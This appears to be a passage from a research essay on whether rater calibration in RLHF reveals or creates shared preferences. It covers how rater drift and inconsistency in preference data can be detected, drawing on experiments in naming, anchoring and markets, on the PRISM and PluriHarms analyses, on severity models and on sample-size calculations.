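To help tell whether calibration reveals a shared standard or creates one, a developer can train separate pools under different leaders and question raters privately after they leave. Two other tests need only one pool and can run during the campaign. In the first, the developer gives trained raters a kind of item their training didn't cover. For example, raters who have learned to pick the shorter kettle advice might next compare cover letters. A general preference for brevity should carry over to the letters, but a rule about household tips may not. In the second, the developer rewords the question without changing its meaning, for example from "Which answer is more useful?" to "Which answer helps the user more?" Raters with a settled preference should answer both versions the same way.

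The procedures that Na, Hazra, Tan, and Ariel and Laban describe include neither separate pools nor later retests. Most AI preference data can't support even the test of wording. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that widely used datasets lack repeated items and alternative wordings, because the same person seldom rates the same output twice. They estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 campaign, so cost is a poor reason to leave out the repeats.

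The nearest evidence therefore comes mostly from experiments in which people named shapes, priced unpleasant noises or traded lottery tickets.

### Groups that invent their own categories

*Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* (Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola, 2021) reports something close to the test of separate pools. The 1,480 participants, all from Mechanical Turk, played a naming game with 1,500 shapes that blended smoothly into one another. In each round, one player saw three shapes, one of them highlighted, and typed a label of up to six characters. A partner then tried to pick out the highlighted shape using only the label. Both players earned 10 cents for a correct pick and lost 1 cent for a wrong one.

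The researchers randomly assigned people to pairs or to groups of 6, 8, 24 or 50, in which partners changed from round to round. After 100 rounds, separate pairs shared only 6 percent of their labels on average and divided up the shapes differently. Longer play entrenched these differences. Separate groups of 50 shared about half of their labels and drew similar boundaries, although the groups had no contact with one another.

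Guilbeault and colleagues attribute this to how often people think of each label. Players came up with nearly 5,000 labels, but only a few, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many people independently. An unusual label can easily catch on in a pair, but in a group of 50, several players are likely to suggest "crab" on their own, and others adopt it after hearing it repeatedly. "Crab" regularly failed to catch on when someone tried it in a pair, so it doesn't seem to win in large groups just because it fits the shapes best.

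To test this explanation, the researchers ran six more groups of 24 and planted about nine people in each who used rare labels, such as "sumo" for the shapes that others called "crab". Every group adopted the planted labels. These groups shared 58 percent of their labels with one another, compared with 35 percent for ordinary groups of 24.

A similar process could make separate rater pools agree without a shared preference. Suppose 60 percent of recruits prefer short answers and 40 percent prefer long ones, and each group adopts the preference most of its members started with. Two groups of three will then settle on the same standard about 54 percent of the time, and two groups of 51 about 86 percent of the time.

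If large pools converge without guidance, we can infer that one view was more common at first, but not that nearly everyone held it. If the same vendor's supervisors trained both pools, we can't safely infer even that the view was more common, because a coordinated minority was enough to make "sumo" win. However, raters may be harder to sway than these players, who earned money by matching and had little reason to care which label won.

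### Consistent prices from an arbitrary number

A person can also judge consistently from an arbitrary starting point. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that their answer might commit them to a purchase. Those whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Their prices depended on an irrelevant number, or anchor, but the order of the prices still made sense, with more than 95 percent of the students valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

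In another experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant noise and then said how much money they would want for hearing it again. Those who had first considered an offer of 10 cents asked for about 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and the difference between them didn't shrink as they gained experience over nine rounds.

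The experiment most like a calibration round put 53 students into eight small markets. They bid for the chance to earn money by listening to the noise, and the experimenter wrote every bid on a board. Some markets began with an anchor of 10 cents and others with $1. Bids tended to converge within seven of the eight markets, but the low-anchor and high-anchor markets didn't move toward each other. Bids for a 60-second noise averaged 67 cents with the low anchor and $2.11 with the high one. Anyone measuring agreement within a single market would have seen it improve but wouldn't have learned that the price level was arbitrary.

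The order of the anchors mattered too. In another experiment, 44 students priced three different noises after considering offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in either that order or the reverse. By the last noise, everyone had seen the same three offers, but students who started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average and those who started with 90 asked for 63. If calibration works the same way, the examples a leader happens to show first could influence labels even after later examples point the other way.

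However, the anchors didn't detectably affect some other judgments of the same noise. When 90 students ranked it among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus, the ranking didn't depend on their anchor. Anchors also didn't significantly affect the 44 students' choices between the noise and a painful squeeze of the finger, although a modest effect could go undetected in such a small group. Anchoring didn't require money. Fifty-nine people who weighed the noise against drinking a vinegar mixture tolerated about twice as much noise after considering three minutes of it as after considering one.

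Calibration might have similarly narrow effects. Raters trained on kettle advice could agree closely about other household tips but still disagree about cover letters as much as before, which would suggest that they had learned a local rule. If they also agreed more about cover letters, they might have a general preference for brevity or might have generalized the rule, so this test is more informative when agreement doesn't carry over.

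Raters also have a better reason to follow a leader's examples than these students had to follow their social security numbers, because the examples show what the developer wants. The experiments show that judgments can be orderly without an underlying preference, but they don't show that calibrated standards are arbitrary.

### Repeated markets

Economists have tested whether repeated feedback corrects people's valuations, as Plott's idea that people discover their preferences implies, or pulls them toward whatever price they see, as the shaping hypothesis holds. Loomes and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two, and their later paper, *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (2007), describes the results. People usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and this gap shrank with repeated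 trading, as if they were correcting an error. But traders also moved their bids toward earlier prices, although those prices gave no information about how much they themselves valued a lottery ticket.

Shaping can even look like correction. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. That price is above what most people offered, so buyers who follow it will bid more next time. When people are selling, the equivalent price is below what most of them asked, so they ask for less. The gap between buying and selling prices closes even if nobody has learned anything about their preferences.

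Loomes and colleagues describe an experiment by Knetsch, Tang and Thaler that shows how much an auction's pricing rule matters. When ten people repeatedly traded coffee mugs in second-price auctions, buyers offered more over time and sellers asked for less. When the ninth-best bid set the price instead, buyers offered less and sellers asked for more.

In a 2007 experiment, Loomes and colleagues again found that the gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience. But people continued to choose one bet while putting a higher price on the other.

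Tufano came closer to testing separate pools. Two hundred students, in 32 markets of five or seven people, said how much money they would want for drinking 60 ml of vinegar mixed with Lucozade, a soft drink. The middle bid set the price, and everyone who had asked for less drank the mixture on the spot. All the students had tasted it beforehand and they traded six times, so they had a fair chance to discover what avoiding it was worth to them.

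In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17 percent of the variation in bids, close to the 16 percent that random assignment alone would produce on average. By the sixth round, they accounted for 57 percent. Bids had become more alike within markets while the markets' averages had moved apart.

Tufano tried to create these differences with anchor prices, but the anchors had no significant effect, possibly because participants answered yes or no to a list of prices instead of naming a figure. Raters who choose between two answers may likewise be less susceptible to anchors than raters who give scores. The markets still diverged, so pools of raters might also diverge even if nobody teaches them opposite rules.

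Isoni and colleagues tested whether such influence lasts. Their 204 participants traded lottery tickets that had a 95 percent chance of paying £1 and a 5 percent chance of paying £50. Before trading, they predicted the price in another market by choosing from a list that emphasized either high or low prices. In the first round, the average price was £10.19 in markets with the high list and £6.90 in markets with the low one. After eight rounds, the difference had fallen from about £3.30 to £1.95 but was still statistically significant.

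In another part of the experiment, the researchers mixed people who held different tickets, which kept the price between £7 and £9. This price was misleadingly high for some traders, whose tickets were worth about £3.40 on average. The researchers then moved these traders into new markets where everyone held the same ticket, so that trading could correct inflated valuations. The influence of the earlier price sometimes weakened but didn't disappear.

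Of these experiments, this one comes closest to following raters after they leave a campaign, and it suggests that a group's influence can outlast the group. But unlike a rater who answers privately six months later, the traders went straight from one market to the next, and their new companions had seen the same misleading prices.

*Market experience eliminates some anomalies—and creates new ones* reports two experiments that found little sign of people following prices, though people did tend to bid less after a bad result. A moderate amount of trading eliminated the usual mismatch between people's choices and their prices, but further trading produced the opposite mismatch. Someone who had stopped after the moderate amount would have concluded that experience makes people consistent. A vendor that ends calibration as soon as kappa reaches its target could make the same mistake.

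### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

If raters have no preference about an item, calibration can't reveal one. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is common in the data behind RLHF, especially on questions about values. They studied the PRISM dataset, in which people scored answers from AI models, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

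The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM were inconsistent (19.9 percent), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent).

Neither figure measures how often raters contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical answers, so in the others the rater may have noticed a real difference. The PRISM rate also depends on which pairs the researchers include, rising to 54.9 percent in a much larger set with the same similarity threshold. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. By the definitions in their appendix, the rater gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, as expected, in about 106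 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases.

In each of the other three pairs, the two versions had the same meaning, which makes these pairs a better test of wording. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7 percent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight, because there were only three pairs and one researcher decided that they were equivalent.

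Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave conflicting scores to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted the cases into four categories, including "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers that people give without having an opinion.

| Category | Cases | Example |
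|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57 percent) | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32 percent) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as confusion about the task | 4 (9 percent) | An answer that merely repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2 percent) | An answer agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

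The researchers chose these cases for their conflicting scores and left out everyone who answered consistently, so we can't infer that 57 percent of all ratings are non-attitudes. They also categorized the cases by their own judgment, generally calling one a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a reasonable preference behind it. It isn't surprising, then, that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were put in that category. The researchers acknowledge that someone with no opinion and someone with a very unstable one could give identical scores.

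The researchers then tested whether inconsistency affects the verdicts a developer would use. They simulated majority votes by five PluriHarms raters on whether each prompt was harmful. Leaving out raters with above-median inconsistency flipped 18.6 percent of the verdicts. The more consistent raters also gave scores 13.2 points higher on average, so the inconsistency wasn't random error that would cancel out.

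But "inconsistent" has a different meaning in this analysis. It describes raters whose scores varied widely among prompts on the same theme, compared with how much their scores varied in general. A careful rater who considers a question about how locks work harmless and a request for a burglary plan dangerous could look inconsistent without changing her mind. Keeping only the more consistent raters flipped 17 verdicts, but keeping only the less consistent ones also flipped 11. Since the paper doesn't report how many would flip after removing half the raters at random, we can't tell how much of the 18.6 percent is due to inconsistency.

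Inattention might explain many of the conflicting scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies vary with a prompt's wording and content, and persist among raters who pass attention checks and judge clear-cut items consistently. But they give no separate figures for those raters, and someone who passes an attention check may still skim a greeting later.

Another objection is that a better statistical model could absorb the noise, for instance by adding parameters for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers answer that different problems need different remedies. A developer should discard a label from someone with no opinion, but should reword a question if the answer depends on its phrasing. They add that standard noise models don't suit inconsistency that leans toward leniency. Their first point is more convincing, because a model could account for each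 rater's severity but could not recover a preference that never existed. They accept that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or reweighting the ratings in this way would produce a better reward model.

Nobody had trained these raters to a shared standard, so the study can't show how consistent a calibrated pool would be. It is more informative about the raters a vendor starts with. If people score the same greeting anywhere from 10 to 100 before training and all give it 80 afterward, the 80 probably came from the training. This argument is much weaker when one answer is clearly better, because the researchers think raters often have stable preferences in such cases.

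A calibrated pool of raters could also pass every consistency test without showing where its standard came from. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will reliably repeat her labels, even if the developer meant something else. Likewise, a rater who has memorized a rule favoring short answers would choose the short kettle answer however the developer phrased the question.

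## What drift is and which checks can detect it

Let $p$ be the probability that a rater picks the shorter answer in a particular pair under a particular version of the guideline. The rater has drifted if $p$ differs between the first week and the tenth. A pool has drifted if the average of $p$ across its raters has changed.

In research on exam scoring, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001) gave drift a longer name in their title, *Detecting Differential Rater Functioning over Time (DRIFT)*. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, call labeling stable if raters treat similar items alike early and late in the process. They attribute instability to carelessness, distraction, tiredness, practice and changes to the guideline. Strictly defined, though, drift excludes label changes caused only by a change to the guideline.

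### Changes that look like drift

A rater can contradict herself without drifting. If she picks the short answer with probability 0.7 every time she sees a particular pair, she will repeat her label only 58 percent of the time, even though that probability is constant. Drift usually changes more of her labels in one direction than the other. It also tends to grow with time, whereas random inconsistency should be about as common after two days as after two months, once she has forgotten her first answer.

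Learning and fatigue both change $p$, so both cause drift, but they call for different responses. A rater who misreads fewer answers after a month of practice has improved, and the developer may want to relabel her early work. A tired rater makes more slips, or starts choosing whichever answer is quicker to read, and should recover after a break. Giving a rater comparable items at the start and end of each day helps separate the two, since fatigue should appear within a day and learning across weeks.

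A pool of raters can drift even if no individual rater does. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer short answers, and the vendor replaces half the pool, chosen at random, with recruits of whom 90 percent prefer them. The share rises to 75 percent, although no rater's preference has changed. The developer can check for this by comparing earlier and later ratings from only the raters who stayed.

Drift is hardest to distinguish from a change in the answers being rated. *Llama 2* describes more than a million comparisons that Meta collected in 14 weekly batches while it kept improving the model that wrote the answers. Over time, raters called more pairs nearly tied and fewer significantly better or worse. Meta attributes this to later models often producing two equally good answers. Someone who saw only the labels might have concluded that the raters had become timid. Meta was also adding raters,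 existing raters were getting used to the task, and the conversations were getting longer, so the labels alone can't show how much each change contributed.

Better answers can also lower agreement if they are closer in quality. If two raters choose independently according to the Bradley-Terry formula, they will agree about 70 percent of the time when one answer leads by 1.5 points, but only 53 percent of the time when it leads by 0.5. A vendor that saw this fall might retrain raters who didn't need it.

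*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a campaign in which Meta kept collecting comparisons of answers from its latest models. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization, a method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. If raters drifted late in such a campaign, earlier labels would dilute the effect on the reward model, but direct preference optimization would use mostly drifted labels.

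### Severity that varies by rater and time

When raters give each item its own score, drift often means that they become stricter or more lenient. Exam researchers study this with the many-facet Rasch model, which separates the quality of a piece of work from the severity of the person scoring it. The usual version gives each rater a single severity. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, starts from a version that gives each rater a separate severity for each period, such as a day:

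$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = D(\theta_j - \beta_{rt} - d_k)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the quality of item $j$, $\beta_{rt}$ is the severity of rater $r$ in period $t$, and $d_k$ is the difficulty of moving up from score $k-1$ to score $k$. $D$ is a scaling constant, which Uto sets at 1.7. A simpler model adds one number per period for the whole pool, but it would show no drift if half the raters became stricter and the other half became more lenient by the same amount.

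The effect is easiest to see when raters only approve or reject an answer. Set $D$ to 1 and $d$ to zero, and the probability of approval is

$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_{rt})}}$$

A rater with a severity of 0 approves an average answer ($\theta = 0$) half the time. If her severity rises to 0.5, she approves it about 38 percent of the time. For an excellent answer ($\theta = 3$), the same change lowers approval only from 95 to 92 percent. A vendor that tests its raters mainly on obvious cases could therefore miss a large change in how they treat ordinary ones.

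Uto's own model adds the assumption that severity usually changes gradually. It draws each severity from a normal distribution centered on the previous one:

$$\beta_{rt} \sim N(\beta_{r,t-1}, \sigma_r)$$

Each rater has their own spread $\sigma_r$, which is close to zero if their severity barely changes and larger if it changes a lot. The model also needs an initial assumption about how large these spreads tend to be. In simulations with few scores per essay, assuming almost no drift led the model to underestimate real changes, while treating each period as unrelated to the last made stable raters look unstable.

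To test the model on real scores, Uto had ten raters grade 134 student essays on a five-point scale over four days. Each rater graded a quarter of the essays each day, in their own random order. Uto also instructed a few extra raters to drift on purpose. The table gives the estimates for five of the raters. Higher numbers mean greater severity.

| Rater | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
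| Rater 3 | −0.94 | −0.97 | −1.00 | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| Rater 4 | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 | 0.37 |
| Rater 6 | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Rater 11, told to become stricter | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Rater 12, told to become more lenient | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.33 |

Rater 3 was lenient but hardly drifted. Rater 4 had a slightly larger spread than Rater 12, who was drifting deliberately, because the spread reflects the size of the daily changes in severity, regardless of direction. Rater 4's severity fell and then rose, ending 0.22 above where it started, while Rater 12's moved steadily and ended 0.76 below its starting point. A vendor should therefore look at the severities as well as the spread.

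The experiment worked partly because every rater graded every essay in random order, so no day had systematically better essays. An AI campaign usually has new answers each week. Uto's model uses only the difference between quality and severity, so a fall in scores in the tenth week could mean that the answers were worse by 0.5 or that the whole pool of raters was stricter by 0.5. The model's estimate would then depend on its starting assumptions. Including some of the first week's answers in every later batch provides a comparison, because the quality of those answers doesn't change.

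### Why comparisons need a different test

Severity cancels out when a rater has to pick one of two answers. If she becomes stricter by 0.5, both answers lose 0.5 points and the difference stays the same:

$$(\theta_A-\beta)-(\theta_B-\beta)=\theta_A-\theta_B$$

A developer that collects only forced choices can therefore ignore this kind of drift.

Raters can also change how much weight they give to a feature, and this doesn't cancel. Suppose answer A about the kettle is better than answer B by 0.5 points, leaving length aside, but B is one unit longer. If the rater gives length a weight of $w$, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

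$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.5-w)}}$$

If the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the rater goes from picking answer A about 57 percent of the time to about 43 percent. She now usually prefers B, although she is no stricter than before and neither answer has changed.

The change would not show up in pairs of equal length. To detect it, a developer could repeat pairs that differ in length and estimate $w$ separately for each week. The same method works for warmth, confidence or the number of warnings, but someone has to think of the feature first. Swapping which answer appears on the left also helps, because a rater who increasingly picks the left-hand answer would otherwise seem to have changed preferences.

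### A shift that many raters share

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain why individual quirks might not average out over thousands of labels, as developers sometimes hope they will, if working conditions affect many raters in the same way. They suggest that people who spend weeks reading about abuse or self-harm may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and put off practical advice. That material could come from the comparisons themselves or from other safety work for the same vendor.

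In their model, the score a rater gives an answer depends on her state $s$, which includes her mood and attention. The probability that she prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for prompt $x$ is then

$$p_s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y|s)-r(x,y'|s)]}}$$

A reward model learns from the average of these probabilities over all the states that raters were in. Suppose raters in their normal state prefer the comforting answer with probability $p_0$, and those under strain prefer it with probability $p_0 + \delta$. If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from raters under strain, the average is

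$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

Suppose $p_0$ is 50 percent, a fifth of labels come from raters under strain, and strain adds 15 points. The average is then 53 percent. Collecting a million labels instead of a thousand gives a more precise estimate of that average but does not change it. The shift would shrink if a smaller share of raters were affected, so a large pool helps only if most of its members work under better conditions.

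Those three points raise the comforting answer's lead in the reward model by about 0.12. Training the chatbot can magnify this, because developers reward high-scoring answers while penalizing the chatbot for moving too far from its starting version. In the idealized case, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With a weak penalty of 0.1, the odds more than triple.

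Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. The standard error of a simple percentage rises from about 1.6 points to 7.2, so a real shift of three points could not be distinguished from random variation.

These values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and have no data showing that preference raters change in this way. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, who do a different job. The arithmetic is sound under its assumptions, and it applies to any shared change, including raters gradually giving more weight to length. To test the part about distress, a developer would need to know what each rater had recently read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their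 hypothesis would be weaker if preferences stayed stable over time once researchers had accounted for topic, model version and guideline.

### What each check detects and misses

No single check covers every kind of drift.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gold items | Raters, or a whole pool, moving away from answers fixed earlier | Drift on questions the gold items don't cover, and errors in the accepted answers |
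| Overlapping labels, with several raters on the same new items | One rater or group moving away from the others | A pool that moves together |
| Old items repeated to the same raters | Changes in a person's judgments and their direction | Small changes hidden by random inconsistency, and changes hidden by memory |
| Rescoring of old items by a later pool | A difference between early and late standards, including one caused by turnover | Whether any individual changed, and which standard is better |
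| Timing logs | Rushing, some fatigue and some use of AI | A new standard applied at the old speed |

Agreement between raters can stay high when they all drift in the same direction. Suppose 90 percent of raters choose the short kettle answer in the first week and 90 percent choose the long one in the tenth. If they choose independently, any two raters agree 82 percent of the time in both weeks. Klie and colleagues note that some projects test each rater against the majority instead of an expert. That test wouldn't detect this drift, because the majority's choice has changed too.

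Gold items would reveal the change if they included answers of different lengths. But they only measure agreement with the original standard, which may have been wrong. Raters might switch to the longer answer because they have seen many users ask follow-up questions that it would have answered. If an expert had marked the short answer as correct in the first week, the raters who understood users better would now fail the gold item. A developer should investigate a fall in gold scores before retraining or firing anyone.

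Some gold items only test whether raters are paying attention. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a dataset of people's preferences between AI answers, reports that 9.4 percent of the tasks in its training phase were attention tests. A queue of tasks couldn't move on to the main collection until raters had passed at least 85 percent of its tests, and the project removed more than 350 raters who repeatedly failed checks. Careful raters can still drift, and their written reasons for choices could offer a clue if, say, they mentioned brevity much more often in later weeks. The project asked for such reasons for 28 percent of choices in the main phase.

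Overlapping labels are most useful when a developer tracks them through the campaign. In *Improving ML Training Data with Gold-Standard Quality Metrics* (2025), raters labeled 35,136 pairs of sentences over three months, with only one rater per pair. Twice a week, several raters also labeled a shared set of 60 to 150 extra pairs. Experienced attorneys examined the disagreements and told individual raters how to improve. The researchers plotted Krippendorff's alpha for each of the 21 sets, along with its moving average and a measure of how much it had varied over the previous five sets.

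*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) warns that a single agreement figure for the whole campaign can hide a drop at the end. If kappa is 0.80 in nine batches and 0.30 in the tenth, the average is still 0.75. The paper recommends starting each batch with a small fixed set of items from training. It also recommends having raters label the same tweets at the same time, because kappa was at least 0.98 when they did so within a minute of each other. Such high agreement on tweet sentiment might also mean that raters were consulting one another. If so, having them work at the same time would make overlapping labels less useful as a check.

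Repeating old items tests individual raters directly. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of contrasting phrases in research papers, had two raters judge whether examples were annoying and hid 80 repeated items among each rater's tasks. One rater kept 61 of the 80 labels and the other kept 67. To look for drift, the researchers counted changes in each direction. The first rater changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which is what random inconsistency would produce. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it.

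They compared these counts using McNemar's test, which calculates how often such a split would occur if both directions were equally likely. Neither rater's result was significant, but the second rater had too few changes for any split to be. Significance at the 5 percent level requires at least six changes, even if all go the same way. This rater labeled the two batches on different days, and their share of "annoying" labels for examples from 2026 papers rose from 5.6 percent in the first to 10 percent in the second. That could be drift or chance, and there were too few repeated items to tell which.

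The study limited the effect of drift by showing items in random order. If a rater becomes more easily annoyed halfway through, the change affects every group of papers about equally, so comparisons between groups are more reliable than the overall percentage. A developer comparing two chatbots can do the same by mixing their answers throughout the campaign instead of testing one chatbot in March and the other in April.

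Having a later pool of raters rescore old items is standard in exam research, where it is called trend scoring. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that the result depends on accounting properly for how the researchers selected the old items. The paper's simulations tested scores with several levels, but approval and rejection are enough to show the problem. Suppose an early pool approved 800 of 1,000 answers. A later pool with the same standard would also approve 800, but because of random inconsistency it would reject 100 that the early pool approved and approve 100 that the early pool rejected.

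Now suppose the developer rescores 200 approved and 200 rejected answers. The later pool will reject about 25 of the first group and approve about 100 of the second. Approval appears to rise from 50 to 69 percent, as if the raters had become much more lenient. Weighting the groups by their original shares gives the correct figure of 80 percent (0.8 × 87.5 percent + 0.2 × 50 percent). Donoghue and Sgammato found that only an analysis that accounted for the selection was effective.

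Even a correct analysis can't show whose standard is better. Klie and colleagues discuss TACRED, a dataset for training models to classify relations in text. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated that about 6.7 percent were wrong. Another team later inspected all the items and put the figure at 23.9 percent. A random sample of 300 would rarely be off by more than about five percentage points, so sample size can't explain the gap. The later team may have applied a stricter standard, or the first inspection may have missed errors.

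### How many items a check needs

Suppose a developer wants to notice if agreement between two raters falls from 80 to 70 percent. It compares separate sets of items from two periods, uses a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The number of items it needs in each period is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.8\times0.2+0.7\times0.3)}{(0.8-0.7)^2}\approx 290$$

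Two raters have to label each item, so this comes to about 580 labels per period. To detect a fall from 80 to 75 percent, the developer would need nearly 1,100 items per period. These figures assume that the items are independent. Several items from one conversation would provide less information than the same number from separate conversations.

Twice-weekly sets of 60 to 150 items give 120 to 300 items a week. With two raters per item, only the largest sets would allow a reliable comparison between consecutive weeks. Smaller sets can still reveal a sudden collapse or a trend over many weeks, especially if more raters label each item.

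Detecting drift usually takes fewer items when raters relabel the same ones than when they label new ones, because differences in difficulty cancel. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends that developers of large models have the same raters relabel 20 to 30 percent of items after one or two weeks. In a campaign with 10,000 pairs, that would be 2,000 to 3,000 repeats, which is plenty for studying the raters as a group. A rater who had labeled only 200 pairs would repeat 40 to 60, enough to detect only large changes in that person's judgments.

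### How often researchers report these checks

Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets and found 298 in which people had labeled or written the data. Of these, 52 percent reported some measure of agreement, 18 percent estimated an error rate, 9 percent used control questions with known answers, and 3 percent filtered out work based on completion time. About a third mentioned no way of estimating quality. The survey didn't count how many papers gave raters old items again, but the earlier search by Abercrombie and colleagues suggests very few did.

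Some researchers may have made checks without reporting them. On the other hand, Klie and colleagues sampled popular datasets from leading conferences, and they think their figures overstate the quality of typical practice. Commercial campaigns may do more or less checking, but developers publish too little about them to tell.

Some of the checks were also too small to reveal drift. Klie and colleagues examined 288 reports of agreement, of which 197 covered a whole dataset, which would let researchers compare early items with late ones. The other 91 covered only part of a dataset, with a median sample of 200 items for the whole campaign, fewer than the 290 needed for a single period. If researchers label all 200 at the start, they have no data on agreement at the end.

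### Raters who use AI

Raters who ask a chatbot for the answer are a newer source of drift. If many of them start doing so partway through a campaign, the pool's labels may move toward the answers the chatbot tends to give, and agreement may rise because the raters are copying similar answers. An update to a popular chatbot could then simultaneously shift the labels of every rater who uses it.

Crowd workers use AI to write responses often enough to be a concern. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 100 of whom had collected written responses from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. The figure rose to 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers may have missed some cases. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI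 to fill in parts of the survey.

Of the 44 researchers, 28 had noticed unusually fast completion and 28 a writing style typical of AI. A developer can reasonably discard impossibly fast work whatever the cause, but a rater can avoid this check by waiting before submitting a copied answer. Cox describes reviewers who check other raters' work for OpenAI. Their instructions are to judge the overall pattern, avoid unreliable AI detection software, and never tell raters what gave them away.

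Some AI help is within the rules, but it can still change the labels. The guideline for human raters in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trained reward models, covers the use of language models and web search. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 raters, those who saw an AI model's suggestions often adopted them, and their labels as a group moved closer to the model's. They felt more confident but didn't work any faster, so the effect wouldn't have shown up in timing logs alone. A vendor that introduces such suggestions partway through a campaign should treat the labels from before and after the change as separate batches.

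When raters only pick A or B, there is no writing style to inspect for signs of chatbot use. Comparing raters' labels doesn't help either, because people who copy the same chatbot will agree. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer have a chatbot label the items too, then compare raters only within groups of items to which the chatbot gave the same label.

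Within such a group, a rater gains a point when she and a colleague give the same label to the same item, and loses a point when her label for one item matches her colleague's label for a different item. Two raters who both copy the chatbot will match as often on different items as on the same item, so their scores will average about zero. Raters who notice something the chatbot missed will match more often on the same item, so their scores will be positive.

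Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels and five kinds of language model, then simulated raters who cheated. The method was robust against raters who copied or guessed on some items. It may fail against a rater who judges each item before deciding whether to use the chatbot's answer instead. It also depends on the developer's chatbot resembling the one the raters use, which the developer may have to guess.

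## Changes in judgment measured in text annotation

The raters in *Consistency is Key* changed about a quarter of their labels after two weeks, which could reflect drift or random inconsistency. Other annotation studies followed raters for longer or recorded which labels they switched to.

### Labels repeated after two weeks

The published version of *Consistency is Key* (2025) gives separate results for four tasks, with 50 texts in each. Raters decided whether a post was offensive in one task and whether a text was positive, negative or objective in another. In the entailment task, they judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the anaphora task, they decided whether an expression referred to anything, unlike the "it" in "it is raining", which doesn't.

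| Task | Two raters gave the same label | One rater repeated her label after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3 percent | 74.4 percent |
| Sentiment | 63.6 percent | 69.2 percent |
| Entailment | 58.6 percent | 72.6 percent |
| Anaphora | 76.2 percent | 80.5 percent |

Raters were most consistent on anaphora. The researchers had expected more consistency on the first two tasks, since people may hold steady opinions about what is offensive even if those opinions differ. The gap between the two columns is widest for entailment, at 14 points, which suggests that some raters had steady but different ideas of what "follows from" means. The gap for sentiment is less than six points, so much of the disagreement there could come from raters who weren't sure of their own answers.

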